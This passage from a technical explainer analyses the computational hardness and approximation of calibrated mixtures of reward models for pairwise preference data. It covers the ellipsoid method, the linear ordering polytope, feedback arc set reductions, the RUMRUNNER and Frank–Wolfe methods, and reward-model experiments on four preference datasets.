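This is surprising, because a yes or no about one point doesn't seem to tell us where to look next. The search uses the ellipsoid method, which keeps a region that still contains the best points and repeatedly cuts it in half:

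1. Start with the outer ball, and call the oracle on its centre.
2. If the centre lies in $K$, discard the half where $f$ is larger than at the centre. If it lies outside, discard a half that contains no point of $K$.
3. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and repeat with its centre.

Each new ellipsoid has at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the volume of the last. The inner ball tells us when to stop. If we shrink $K$ towards its best point by a factor of $\varepsilon$, we get a small copy of $K$ in which every point is good enough. This copy has at least the volume of a ball of radius $\varepsilon r$. Once the ellipsoid is smaller than that, the method must have discarded some point of the copy. It can't have done so after a "no", since those cuts remove only points outside $K$. It must have done so after a "yes", and the centre at that step was at least as good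 as the discarded point. The number of steps is therefore at most about

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon r}.$$

After a "no", the method also has to find a half that contains no point of $K$. The three-response polytope shows how this is possible. Suppose the oracle rejects the table with $p_{ab} = p_{bc} = p_{ca} = 0.72$. We know that the table with 1/2 everywhere lies inside, so we can bisect the line between the two tables and find that it leaves the polytope at 2/3. Next, we raise $p_{ab}$ by 0.01, keep $p_{bc}$ fixed, and bisect again to find where $p_{ca}$ now reaches the boundary. The answer is 0.01 lower than before. The same happens if we raise $p_{bc}$ instead. Near this point, the boundary must therefore be

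$$p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{ca} = 2.$$

We have recovered a triangle inequality using only yes-or-no answers, with about $d$ bisections in $d$ dimensions. This can fail near an edge, where the bisections may reach different facets, but starting from a random nearby point makes failure unlikely. Yin Tat Lee, Aaron Sidford and Santosh Vempala published a method of this kind in 2018. The original theorem builds on 1976 work by David Yudin and Arkadi Nemirovski, which finds its cuts differently and needs no randomness.

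### Why optimising is no harder than testing

An optimisation algorithm can also be used to test membership. Suppose an oracle finds the ranking with the highest total for any weights on the pairwise preferences, which is the Kemeny problem in another form. A table lies outside the polytope exactly when some weights give it a higher total than every ranking. We can search for such weights with the ellipsoid method. For each candidate, the oracle returns the best ranking. If that ranking's total is at least as high as the table's, the candidate fails, and we can rule out half of the remaining candidates because any weights that work must give the table a higher total than that ranking.

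If the search finds no such weights, the table lies in the polytope, and a linear program can build a perfectly calibrated mixture from the rankings the oracle returned. So a fast method for Kemeny rankings would give a fast method for calibrated mixtures. The hardness proof shows the converse, so the two problems are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

The same equivalence makes it easy to test membership in the polytope of perfect pairings, because Edmonds's algorithm optimises over it in polynomial time.

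### Two balls around the even split

To apply the theorem to the linear ordering polytope, we need the two balls. Halpern and colleagues centre both on the table where every fraction is 1/2, which we get by weighting all rankings equally. A single ranking differs from this table by 1/2 on each of the $d$ pairs, so every vertex lies at distance $\sqrt{d}/2$ from the centre, and this distance is the outer radius $R$.

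The inner ball comes from McGarvey's construction, in which two annotators agree on one pair and cancel out on all the others. Their table has a 1 for that pair and 1/2 everywhere else. Doing this for every pair, in both directions, gives $2d$ tables. Each lies at distance 1/2 from the centre, along one of the axes. By mixing them we can reach every table whose differences from 1/2, summed over the pairs, come to at most 1/2. A table at distance $s$ from the centre has differences that sum to at most $s\sqrt{d}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The polytope therefore contains the ball of radius

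$$r = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{d}}.$$

The preprint by Halpern and colleagues gives twice this radius, $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is too large for small $m$. With three responses it is about 0.58, but the cube of all conceivable tables extends only 0.5 from its centre to each face. The error comes from the claim that McGarvey's tables can be mixed into any table whose fractions all lie within $1/d$ of 1/2, when this is guaranteed only for fractions within $1/(2d)$ of 1/2.

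A different argument gives the exact radius. Suppose each pair has an arbitrary weight $c_{ij}$ and a ranking is drawn uniformly at random. The total weight of the pairs in which the ranking prefers $i$ to $j$ has variance at least $\frac{1}{12}\sum c_{ij}^2$, so some ranking's total differs from the average by at least $\sqrt{\sum c_{ij}^2/12}$. The reverse of that ranking differs by the same amount in the other direction. The polytope therefore extends at least $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.289, from the centre in every direction. The triangle inequalities lie at exactly this distance, so no larger ball fits. The published radius, $1/\sqrt{d}$, is at most 0.26 for six or more responses, so it is correct there, although the published argument doesn't prove it. For five or fewer responses it is too large.

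None of this affects the theorem, because the running time depends only on the logarithm of the radius. Chang and colleagues show how little the constant matters. In their proof that membership is NP-hard for random utility models, they take the average of $d + 1$ particular rankings as the centre and use a general lemma about polytopes, which guarantees only an inner radius of $2^{-42m^{12}}$. The table shows the bound on the number of steps for 20 responses, with $\varepsilon = 1/(2d)$:

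| Inner radius | Value for 20 responses | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{12}$ (exact) | 0.289 | 661,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{d}$ (preprint) | 0.073 | 762,000 |
| $1/(2\sqrt{d})$ (McGarvey's tables) | 0.036 | 812,000 |
| $2^{-42m^{12}}$ (general lemma) | about $10^{-5 \times 10^{16}}$ | $9 \times 10^{21}$ |

Halving the radius adds less than 7% to the number of steps. Even the last bound is polynomial in $m$, which is enough for a proof of NP-hardness.

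### Counting backward arrows with a linear function

Take any directed graph whose vertices are the $m$ responses, with at most one arrow between any two. An arrow from $i$ to $j$ points backwards in a ranking that puts $j$ above $i$. For any table of fractions, let

$$B(p) = \sum_{i \to j} p_{ji},$$

where the sum runs over the arrows. For a single ranking, $B$ is the number of backward arrows. For a mixture, it is the average number of backward arrows in its rankings, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value it includes. The minimum of $B$ over the polytope is therefore the size of the minimum feedback arc set.

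$B$ ranges from 0 to at most $d$, so running the ellipsoid method with $\varepsilon$ slightly below $1/(2d)$ returns a table whose $B$ is less than 1/2 above the minimum. The minimum is a whole number, so rounding this $B$ to the nearest whole number gives the minimum exactly. A fast membership test would thus solve minimum feedback arc set in polynomial time. Membership is therefore NP-hard, and by the first step, so is finding a perfectly calibrated mixture.

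The returned table usually isn't a single ranking, but the proof only needs the minimum. To recover the best ordering as well, we can delete each arrow in turn, putting it back unless the minimum drops by 1. The remaining arrows contain no cycle, so we can order the responses to follow all of them.

The smallest interesting graph has three arrows, from a to b, from b to c and from c to a. Here

$$B(p) = p_{ba} + p_{cb} + p_{ac} = 3 - (p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{ca}).$$

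By the triangle inequality, $B$ is at least 1 on the polytope. The rankings abc, bca and cab all give $B = 1$, as does any mixture of them. If we allowed every table in the cube, the minimum would be 0, at the corner where everyone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

The ellipsoid method has to find the 1 without knowing the triangle inequality in advance. By symmetry, the three fractions around the cycle stay equal at every step:

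| Step | Each fraction around the cycle | In the polytope? | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | yes | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.625 | yes | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.719 | no | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.648 | yes | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.701 | no | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.662 | yes | 1.02 |

The accepted values of $B$ approach 1. The second already rounds to the right answer, although the general bound requires about 70 steps to guarantee this. If the oracle accepted every table in the cube, the fractions would keep rising towards 1 and $B$ would fall towards 0. Minimising $B$ over the cube is trivial because we can set each fraction separately, so all the difficulty of the feedback arc set problem is in the oracle's answers.

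Chang and colleagues write that others had noted that membership is hard, but that they themselves knew of no detailed proof. Halpern and colleagues had given one for pairwise fractions the year before. Chang and colleagues start from a weighted version of the ordering problem, whose optimum may not be a whole number, so they can't find it by rounding. Instead, they prove that every facet has an inequality of at most $6m^6$ bits, which is short enough for the method to find the optimum exactly.

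They also show that finding the table in the polytope closest to a given one is hard. The distance is zero exactly when the given table is in the polytope, so a fast way to find the closest table would also be a fast membership test. When annotators' votes form a table that no mixture can produce, a developer therefore can't avoid the difficulty by looking for the mixture with the smallest mean squared error.

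### A short proof that a mixture exists

The membership problem is also in NP. If a table lies in the polytope, a list of at most $d + 1$ rankings with their weights proves it, and we can check the list quickly.

This counts as short evidence only if the weights don't take too many digits to write down. Carathéodory's procedure can continue until the remaining weights are the only solution to a set of linear equations. The coefficients are zeros and ones, and the right-hand sides are the given fractions and a 1. By Cramer's rule, each weight is a ratio of two determinants. For 20 responses, the denominator is the determinant of a matrix with at most 191 rows and columns, so it has at most 724 binary digits. The numerator also involves the given fractions, so its length depends on theirs, but it stays polynomial in the size of the input.

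Membership is therefore NP-complete under reductions that can call the oracle any number of times within polynomial time. Many textbooks use a stricter definition, in which the reduction turns each instance of one problem into a single instance of the other with the same answer. The ellipsoid argument doesn't meet that definition, because it makes many calls and each depends on the answers to earlier ones.

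Proving that a table is impossible is harder. A violated triangle inequality is a short proof, but some impossible tables satisfy every triangle inequality. Another violated inequality could serve as proof, but only if we show that every ranking satisfies it, which can be as hard as the original problem. Unless NP = coNP, some impossible tables have no short proof. Anyone can verify a mixture that a developer's algorithm returns, but there may be no quick way to check a report that none exists.

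### The same argument for cuts

The proof uses few properties of rankings, and it works almost unchanged for the cut polytope, which comes from the MAX CUT problem. Suppose each person divides the $m$ items into two groups instead of ranking them. Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of people who put $i$ and $j$ in different groups. The cut polytope is the set of all tables of values $q_{ij}$ that some distribution over divisions produces.

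If each item goes into a random group, every $q_{ij}$ is 1/2. If we put $i$ and $j$ in different groups and place the rest at random, $q_{ij}$ becomes 1 and every other entry stays at 1/2. Putting them in the same group instead makes $q_{ij}$ 0. Doing this for every pair gives the same $2d$ points as McGarvey's construction for rankings, so the same two balls work here, with radii $1/(2\sqrt{d})$ and $\sqrt{d}/2$.

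The number of graph edges between the two groups is the sum of $q_{ij}$ over the edges. This is again a linear function whose maximum is a whole number, so a fast membership test would solve MAX CUT. In a triangle, any division separates at most two of the three pairs, so the maximum is 2 over the cut polytope and 3 over the cube. Membership is in NP for the same reason as before, with divisions in place of rankings.

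A closely related problem is to decide whether points in some space can reproduce a given table of distances, where the distance between two points is the sum of their differences in each coordinate. David Avis and Michel Deza proved in 1991 that this problem is NP-complete.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 requires every fraction to match exactly and doesn't cover the problem where a small average error is allowed. The reduction calls the oracle on tables that can lie extremely close to the boundary of the polytope and whose fractions can have very long denominators. With four votes per pair, every fraction is a multiple of 1/4, and the proof doesn't show that such tables are hard. It also doesn't identify a particular hard table. It shows only that no fast algorithm can answer correctly on every table the search queries.

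The theorem also applies only when the number of responses can grow without limit. With eight responses, a linear program with one weight for each of the 40,320 rankings and 29 equations finds a perfect mixture or shows that none exists. Of these equations, 28 match the fractions and one makes the weights sum to 1. More careful methods can handle some larger cases. Chang and colleagues' method finds the closest table in the polytope, to a chosen accuracy, for up to 35 alternatives on a desktop computer with 32 GB of graphics memory. An earlier method can take more than seven days at that size. Most preference datasets have only a few responses per prompt, so this kind of hardness wouldn't affect them.

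Finally, the theorem assumes that the reward functions can produce every ranking. Linear rewards with a small, fixed number of features can produce relatively few. If annotators and mixtures use only such rewards, a linear program with one weight per feasible ranking finds a perfect mixture in polynomial time. But with hundreds of features, as in reward models based on language models, a linear reward can usually produce every ranking of the responses to a prompt, so the theorem applies.

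Restricting the rewards can make an easy case hard. When each prompt has two responses and the rewards can take any form, the threshold construction always gives a perfect mixture. With linear rewards, the possible tables are mixtures of the preference patterns that a single $\theta$ can produce across all prompts. Optimising over these patterns is the halfspace problem described earlier, which is NP-hard when the number of features can grow. Finding a perfectly calibrated mixture of linear rewards is therefore also NP-hard, by the equivalence between optimisation and membership, even with two responses per prompt.

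## Can an approximately calibrated mixture be found efficiently?

An approximately calibrated mixture can be found efficiently for a single prompt if a fixed average error is acceptable. *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a polynomial-time algorithm that takes any table of preference fractions and returns a mixture of rankings that is, on average over the pairs, almost as close to the table as any mixture can be. The paper calls this mixture a random utility model and takes its examples from elections and head-to-head competitions. Halpern and colleagues don't mention the algorithm, but it applies to the setting of their hardness theorem, which has one prompt and a known fraction for every pair.

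The two results are compatible because the hardness proof relies on distinguishing orderings that differ by a single backward arrow, which is one pair in 190 for twenty responses. An algorithm that may be wrong by 0.01 per pair can't make that distinction, so it can't solve minimum feedback arc set.

### A linear program with one weight per ranking

Let $x^\sigma_{ij}$ be 1 if the ranking $\sigma$ puts $i$ above $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $d = m(m-1)/2$ be the number of pairs. The algorithm starts from the linear program

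$$\text{minimise } \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i<j} e_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big|\sum_\sigma w_\sigma x^\sigma_{ij} - p_{ij}\Big| \leq e_{ij}, \quad \sum_\sigma w_\sigma = 1, \quad w_\sigma \geq 0.$$

The linear program minimises the average absolute difference between the mixture's fraction and the annotators'. For twenty responses it has $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ weights, too many to write down, but only 381 constraints apart from the conditions $w_\sigma \geq 0$.

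Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value and with the roles of variables and constraints exchanged. Here the dual is

$$\text{maximise } D - \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,p_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,x^\sigma_{ij} \geq D \ \text{ for every ranking } \sigma, \quad |c_{ij}| \leq \frac{1}{d}.$$

The dual has only 191 unknowns for twenty responses, but one constraint for every ranking. A solution to it proves that some error is unavoidable. For example, if three responses have majorities of 0.7 around a cycle, each of the three majority preferences can be given the weight −1/3. A ranking satisfies at most two of these preferences, so its weighted total is at least −2/3, while the table's is −0.7. The difference, about 0.033, is a lower bound on the average gap of any mixture. An equal mixture of the rankings abc, bca and cab achieves this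 bound.

The ellipsoid method can solve the dual if an oracle can find a violated constraint whenever there is one. For given weights $c_{ij}$, that means finding the ranking with the lowest total, which is the weighted minimum feedback arc set problem again. The algorithm therefore settles for an approximate oracle:

1. Guess an error level, and use the ellipsoid method to search for weights $c_{ij}$ and a number $D$ that prove this much error unavoidable.
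2. At each candidate, ask the oracle for a ranking with a low total. If the total is below $D$, the ranking rules out the candidate and the search moves on. Binary search over the error level finds roughly the highest one that the dual can prove.
3. Collect the rankings that the oracle returned. There are only polynomially many.
4. Solve the original linear program with weights for these rankings alone.

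The last step loses little, because the search used only the collected rankings to show that no higher error level can be proved. The dual and the original program, when restricted to those rankings, therefore both have nearly the same value as the full dual.

### Sorting responses into tiers

The approximate oracle comes from a 1999 algorithm by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan. It finds a ranking whose total is at most a small fixed amount $\delta$ above the lowest (an additive approximation). This is possible because $|c_{ij}| \leq 1/d$, so no small group of pairs can change the total much.

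We can see why by sorting the responses into a few tiers instead of ranking them fully. If 100 responses go into ten tiers of ten, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs are in the same tier, and ordering those pairs arbitrarily changes the total by at most 0.09. We only have to choose a tier for each response, and using more tiers makes the loss smaller.

There are still $10^{100}$ ways to choose. Frieze and Kannan reduce the number by approximating the table of weights with a sum of a few rectangular blocks, each with a constant weight. Responses that belong to the same blocks are then interchangeable, so only the number of each kind in each tier matters. The number of kinds depends on $\delta$ but not on $m$. One run takes on the order of

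$$\frac{m}{\delta^4} + 2^{1/\delta^2}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, and succeeds with probability at least 2/3. Repeating it makes failure as unlikely as we want.

With this oracle, Almanza and colleagues find in polynomial time a mixture whose average gap is at most $2\delta$ above the smallest possible. The tolerance $\delta$ can be any constant, or can shrink in proportion to $(\log m)^{-0.49}$ as the number of responses $m$ grows. At that rate, going from 100 responses to a million lowers $\delta$ by only about 42%.

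The squared gap on a pair is never larger than the gap itself. If some population could produce the table, the smallest possible error is 0, so for any fixed $\varepsilon$ the algorithm finds an ε-calibrated mixture in polynomial time. We can then sample from this mixture to get a small one. The earlier argument for sampling annotators gave no way to build the mixture from preference fractions alone, but the algorithm does.

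The running time is polynomial only in $m$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the second term is $2^{100}$, and the ellipsoid method is also slow, so the algorithm is impractical, although its existence proves that the problem is tractable.

### How close real tables come

For their experiments, Almanza and colleagues use RUMRUNNER, a practical version that replaces both slow parts. It starts with a single ranking and solves the linear program for the rankings it has so far. It then takes the weights $c_{ij}$ from the dual solution and searches for a ranking that violates its constraint. The search starts from a random ranking and moves responses one at a time as long as this lowers the total, with up to 100 random starts. If RUMRUNNER finds a violating ranking, it adds that ranking to the list and solves the program again. Otherwise it stops.

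The search can miss a violating ranking, so RUMRUNNER is not guaranteed to find the best mixture. If the mixture it finds is the best one, a single exact feedback arc set calculation at the end can confirm this. For a dataset with 35 alternatives, the final weights involved only 28 of them, and the exact calculation took less than a minute. For Jester, which contains ratings of 100 jokes, the same check would take about $10^{32}$ steps, so nobody knows whether the mixture RUMRUNNER found is optimal.

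The mixtures reproduced the election tables perfectly, and the average gap on tables from other sources was at most about 0.001. This suggests that tables based on plenty of data lie inside the linear ordering polytope or very close to it. The result is weaker evidence about datasets with four votes per pair, where sampling noise alone often produces a table outside the polytope.

A close fit also doesn't mean better predictions. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2023) held out a fifth of the choices in seven datasets and compared how well several methods predicted them. With two options per choice, the mixture's prediction error on people's preferences among ten kinds of sushi was 0.023, against 0.054 for Bradley–Terry. But using the fractions in the training data as predictions also gave 0.023. On an election with 13 candidates,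 the mixture and the training fractions both had an error of 0.107, and Bradley–Terry did slightly better at 0.100. The mixture matches the training fractions so closely that it reproduces their noise too.

In the same experiments, the fitted mixtures had an error of 0 on pairs for all eight datasets and always used $d + 1$ rankings, from 16 for six alternatives to 121 for sixteen. This number equals Carathéodory's bound. It is also about what one would expect from a linear program, since standard solvers return a solution with no more non-zero variables than the program has independent constraints.

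### Choices from more than two options

Chierichetti and colleagues extend the algorithm to data in which people choose a favourite from sets of $k$ responses. The linear program has constraints for the share of people who choose each response in each set. The oracle must solve a generalisation of the feedback arc set problem, in which every set has a penalty that depends on which of its responses the ranking puts first.

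Sorting into tiers still works. If the best member of a set is alone in its tier, the tiers determine which response wins, and few sets fail this condition when there are many tiers. The error on a set is the sum of the gaps for its members, so it can be as large as 2. For any fixed $k$ and $\delta$, the algorithm runs in time $m^{O(k)}$ and finds a mixture whose average error is at most $\delta$ above the minimum.

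This needs data on every set of size $k$, and twenty responses form 15,504 sets of size five. They prove that an algorithm that must choose its sets in advance can't skip a large share of them and still predict well on every set. Suppose everyone has the same ranking, and five particular responses are at the bottom. Any other set of five contains a higher response, which wins, so only a question about those exact five reveals which of them people like best. An algorithm that asks about half the sets misses this one with probability 1/2, and if it does, its expected error on this set is at least $2 - 2/k$, which is 1.6 for $k = 5$.

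Larger sets are also harder to fit. With sets of five options, the error was 0.0002 for sushi, where everyone had ranked all ten kinds, but 0.054 for an election with 11 candidates. No mixture can get below 0.052 in that election, so almost all of this error is unavoidable. Voters could rank only some of the candidates, so different sets reflect the choices of different voters.

### Adding the most useful ranking at each step

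A simpler method reaches a similar result without the dual or the ellipsoid method. It starts with no rankings and at each step adds the one that minimizes the mean squared error of the equally weighted mixture. This is a variant of the Frank–Wolfe method. Each step moves the mixture towards one corner of the linear ordering polytope, and the mixture approaches the point in the polytope closest to the annotators' table. Neither Almanza and colleagues nor Halpern and colleagues describe the method in this form, but a short calculation shows that it works.

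Let $x_{ij}$ be the fractions of the mixture after $k - 1$ steps. Adding a ranking $y$ changes the error on a pair to

$$\left(\frac{(k-1)\,x_{ij} + y_{ij}}{k} - p_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Since $y_{ij}$ is 0 or 1, it equals its square, so the expression is linear in $y_{ij}$. Choosing the best ranking is therefore a weighted Kemeny problem, in which the weights favour the preferences that the mixture underrepresents.

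Suppose that the table comes from a population, and that we add the ranking of a random annotator instead of the best one. On average $y_{ij}$ equals $p_{ij}$, so the expected error is $\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^2 E_{k-1}$ plus at most $\frac{1}{4k^2}$, where $E_{k-1}$ is the error before the step. The best ranking does at least as well, which gives

$$k^2 E_k \leq (k-1)^2 E_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad E_k \leq \frac{1}{4k}.$$

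This is the same bound as for sampling annotators, but it needs only the preference fractions. For the seven annotators of earlier sections, the first four steps are:

| Step | Ranking added | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcd | 0.126 | 0.250 |
| 2 | bdca | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 3 | cabd | 0.004 | 0.083 |
| 4 | abdc | 0.002 | 0.063 |

No annotator holds either of the first two rankings. A fifth ranking would raise the error slightly, to 0.005, because all the weights must stay equal. Refitting the weights after each step avoids this increase.

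An additive approximation is enough here too. If each step uses a ranking within $\delta$ of the best, with the weights scaled to at most $1/d$ as before, the same calculation gives

$$E_k \leq \frac{1}{4k} + \delta\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

The errors of individual steps don't accumulate, because we add each new ranking with a smaller weight than the one before. Fifty rankings and a $\delta$ of 0.0049 are enough for an error of 0.01. If no mixture reproduces the table, the steps approach the closest mixture, and with an exact oracle the excess error is at most $(1 + \ln k)/(4k)$. Halpern and colleagues' heuristic has the same structure, with a neural network in place of each new ranking.

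### Where approximation becomes hard

An efficient algorithm can achieve a fixed average error, or even one that shrinks like $(\log m)^{-0.49}$, but not one that shrinks like a power of $1/m$, unless P = NP. This limit doesn't appear in either paper, but it follows from the hardness of the feedback arc set problem on tournaments.

Suppose that a single annotator judges each pair, so that every fraction is 0 or 1 and the table is a tournament. The gap on a pair is then the total weight of the rankings that contradict the vote. The average gap of a mixture is the average share of backward arrows in its rankings, and its smallest possible value is the minimum number of backward arrows in any ranking, divided by $d$. An algorithm that always gets within less than $1/d$ of the smallest average gap would therefore determine that minimum number exactly.

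We can extend this to larger errors by replacing each response with $N$ copies. Each copy keeps the original's arrows to and from the copies of other responses, and we put the copies of each response in a fixed order. This multiplies the minimum number of backward arrows by exactly $N^2$. One extra backward arrow in the original tournament thus becomes $N^2$ extra arrows, about a $2/m^2$ share of all pairs. If $N = m^{19}$, there are $M = m^{20}$ copies, and this share is $2/M^{0.1}$. A higher power of $m$ makes the exponent of $M$ smaller, so for every fixed $c > 0$ it is NP-hard to get within $1/M^c$ of the best average gap.

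For tables that some population could produce, the best average gap is 0 and this argument doesn't apply. Yi-Kai Liu proved a version of the Grötschel–Lovász–Schrijver theorem for membership tests that can be wrong very near the boundary. Together with the proof of Theorem 1, Liu's result implies that getting the error below some fixed power of $1/m$ is NP-hard for these tables too.

A developer might instead want to limit the largest gap on any pair. Minimising it exactly is NP-hard, as it is for the mean squared error. Almanza and colleagues show that their method also fails to approximate the minimum. The dual for the largest gap limits only the sum of the $|c_{ij}|$, so all the weight can fall on a few pairs. Those pairs can form a graph with only a few arrows per response, and for some such graphs it is NP-hard to find the lowest total even to within a certain constant. Their result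 concerns only the oracle, so a different method might still come within a small constant of the minimum.

We could also restrict the number of reward functions. Even with only one, the exact problem is NP-hard, because the best single ranking is a Kemeny ranking. But approximation is possible for any fixed number $k$. If we sort the responses into $t$ tiers separately for each of the $k$ rankings, each response gets one of $t^k$ labels. The error on a pair depends only on the two labels, except for the roughly $k/t$ of pairs that share a tier in some ranking. Chierichetti and colleagues use a theorem, proved by Warren Schudy among others, that such labelling problems can be solved to within any fixed average error in polynomial time. If we also try a grid of possible weights, we get a mixture of $k$ rankings that is nearly as good as the best one of that size. This is impractical because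 there are too many labels, a million for three rankings with 100 tiers each.

These positive results assume that a reward function can rank the responses in any order. With linear rewards and many features, even a constant error can be computationally hard to achieve. Suppose each prompt has two responses and one vote, and some linear reward agrees with 99% of the votes. That reward alone has a mean squared error of 0.01. If an algorithm always found a mixture with an error below 0.24, the average gap between the mixture's predictions and the votes would be below 0.49, so at least one of its reward functions would agree with more than 51% of the votes. By Guruswami and Raghavendra's theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a reward function unless P = NP. An equal mixture of any $\theta$ and its opposite $-\theta$ already has an error of 0.25, so under the same assumption,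 no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much lower error than this trivial mixture.

### Fractions that follow the Bradley–Terry model

Some tables are easy because we know a population that would produce them. If the fractions follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the rewards are simple to compute: set one response's reward to 0 and give every other response $i$ the reward $\log(p_{i1}/p_{1i})$, where 1 is the reference response. To draw a ranking, add independent random noise to each reward and sort the responses by the result. The noise must have the standard Gumbel distribution, which we can generate as $-\log(-\log U)$ from a uniform random number $U$ between 0 and 1. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so

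$$\Pr(r_i + G_i > r_j + G_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = p_{ij}.$$

For example, let a, b and c have the rewards $\log 4$, $\log 2$ and 0. Bradley–Terry then predicts that 2/3 of annotators prefer a to b, 2/3 prefer b to c and 4/5 prefer a to c. The noisy rewards produce the six rankings with these probabilities:

| abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.381 | 0.190 | 0.229 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.048 |

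The weights of the rankings that place a above b add up to 0.667, as they should. With more responses there are too many rankings to list, but $k$ rankings drawn at random from the mixture give an expected error of at most $1/(4k)$, the same bound as for $k$ random annotators.

A developer with one well-fitted Bradley–Terry model could therefore build a calibrated mixture without further training. However, the members wouldn't be very useful as points of view, because the noise for each response is independent. A member may rank a short answer first on one prompt and a long one first on the next for no reason, and it may rate two nearly identical responses very differently. The method also can't reproduce a majority cycle, because a Bradley–Terry model can't produce one.

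### Linear rewards with few features

Linear rewards with few features are the other easy case, because the linear program needs a weight only for each ranking that some $\theta$ can produce. With two features, we can list these rankings by turning $\theta$ through a full circle and recording each change of order. In 1967 Thomas Cover derived the number of rankings for feature vectors in general position. For ten responses it is:

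| Features | Rankings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,742 |
| 4 | 18,990 |
| 9 or more | 3,628,800 |

With two features, finding a perfectly calibrated mixture for ten responses means finding 90 weights that satisfy 46 equations, which a computer can do easily. If no perfect mixture exists, minimising the average gap is still a linear program, and minimising the mean squared error is a convex problem of the same size.

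The method extends to many prompts, where one $\theta$ has to determine the order of every pair in the dataset. With two features, $n$ pairs have at most $2n$ patterns of preferences, so a dataset of 40,000 comparisons has at most 80,000. With three features, the limit for the same dataset rises to about 1.6 billion.

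## How are calibrated mixtures fitted in practice, and how well do they fit?

The approximation algorithms with guarantees return rankings of the responses they were given, but a developer needs reward functions that can also score new responses. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that trains one neural reward model at a time. This heuristic has no guarantee on its final error, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

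### Training each reward on the remaining error

Optimising a whole mixture at once would mean searching over the weights and the parameters of several large networks together. The heuristic, a form of forward stagewise additive modelling, splits this into smaller problems. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function:

1. Train a first reward model so that $\sigma(r(i) - r(j))$ is close to $p_{ij}$, measured by squared error.
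2. For each pair, compute the residual $e_{ij} = p_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}$, where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the current mixture's fraction.
3. Train a new reward model to minimise the average of $\left(e_{ij} - \sigma(r(i) - r(j))\right)^2$.
4. Keep all the reward models fixed, and reset their weights to minimise the mixture's mean squared error on the training data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mixture is large enough or the error on separate validation data stops falling.

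During training, the logistic function replaces a vote of 0 or 1, which would give gradient descent no slope to follow. The mixture itself uses only the order of each model's rewards. A first model could therefore fit a three-to-one vote perfectly in training, with $\sigma = 3/4$, and still have an error of 1/16 on that pair in the mixture.

Step 4 is easy because $\hat p_{ij}$ is linear in the weights and the problem is convex, with one variable per reward model. It also can't raise the training error, since a useless new model can get a weight of 0.

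The loss in step 3 depends on which response in a pair is listed first. Suppose 3/4 of annotators prefer $i$ to $j$ and the mixture gives $i$ all its weight. If the dataset lists $i$ first, the residual is −1/4, and the loss correctly pushes the new model towards $j$. If it lists $j$ first, the residual is +1/4 and the best value of $\sigma(r(j) - r(i))$ is 1/4, so the new model scores $i$ higher, as the mixture already does. Including every pair in both orders fixes this. The best value of $\sigma(r(i) - r(j))$ is then $1/2 + e_{ij}$, clipped to $[0, 1]$, and the new model gives the higher score to whichever response the mixture underrepresents.

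The seven annotators of earlier sections show how the method works in the ideal case. Suppose each step after the first adds the ranking with the largest total residual over the preferences it contains:

| Step | Ranking added | Weights, in order of addition | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcd | 1 | 0.126 |
| 2 | dcba | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.030 |
| 3 | bdca | 0.61, 0.14, 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 4 | cabd | 0.41, 0.01, 0.31, 0.26 | 0.002 |
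| 5 | abdc | 0.29, 0, 0.29, 0.29, 0.14 | 0 |

The second ranking, dcba, is the first one reversed, so it puts d above b, although all seven annotators prefer b. The mixture already had that pair right, so the pair's residual was 0 and the loss did not penalize choosing a ranking that reversed it. Resetting the weights corrects this error, and by the fifth step dcba has a weight of 0.

A neural network may not find the best ranking at each step. Even for linear rewards, finding the best ranking is the halfspace problem, which is NP-hard. Each extra reward model also requires a modest fine-tuning run. Halpern and colleagues trained each model for a single pass over the data on one H100 GPU.

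### Eight reward models on four datasets

They fitted eight reward models to each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

| Dataset | Pairs | Training / test prompts | Annotators per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4,791 / 532 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 9,402 / 1,000 | 10 | 76% |
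| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 10,000 / 1,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 729 / 845 | 7.56 | 84% |

The ten annotators in PersonalLLM are reward models, not people. The experiment uses only the small part of Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of post summaries, in which at least two people judged the same pair. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so 11,000 prompts give at most 11,000 different pairs, and the figure of 21,000 probably counts responses.

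Halpern and colleagues compared the mixtures with the lowest error possible for any single deterministic reward, which is $\min(p, 1-p)^2$ on a pair with vote fraction $p$. On held-out prompts, mixtures of two to four reward models had lower error than this on all four datasets. The gains tapered off at around six models.

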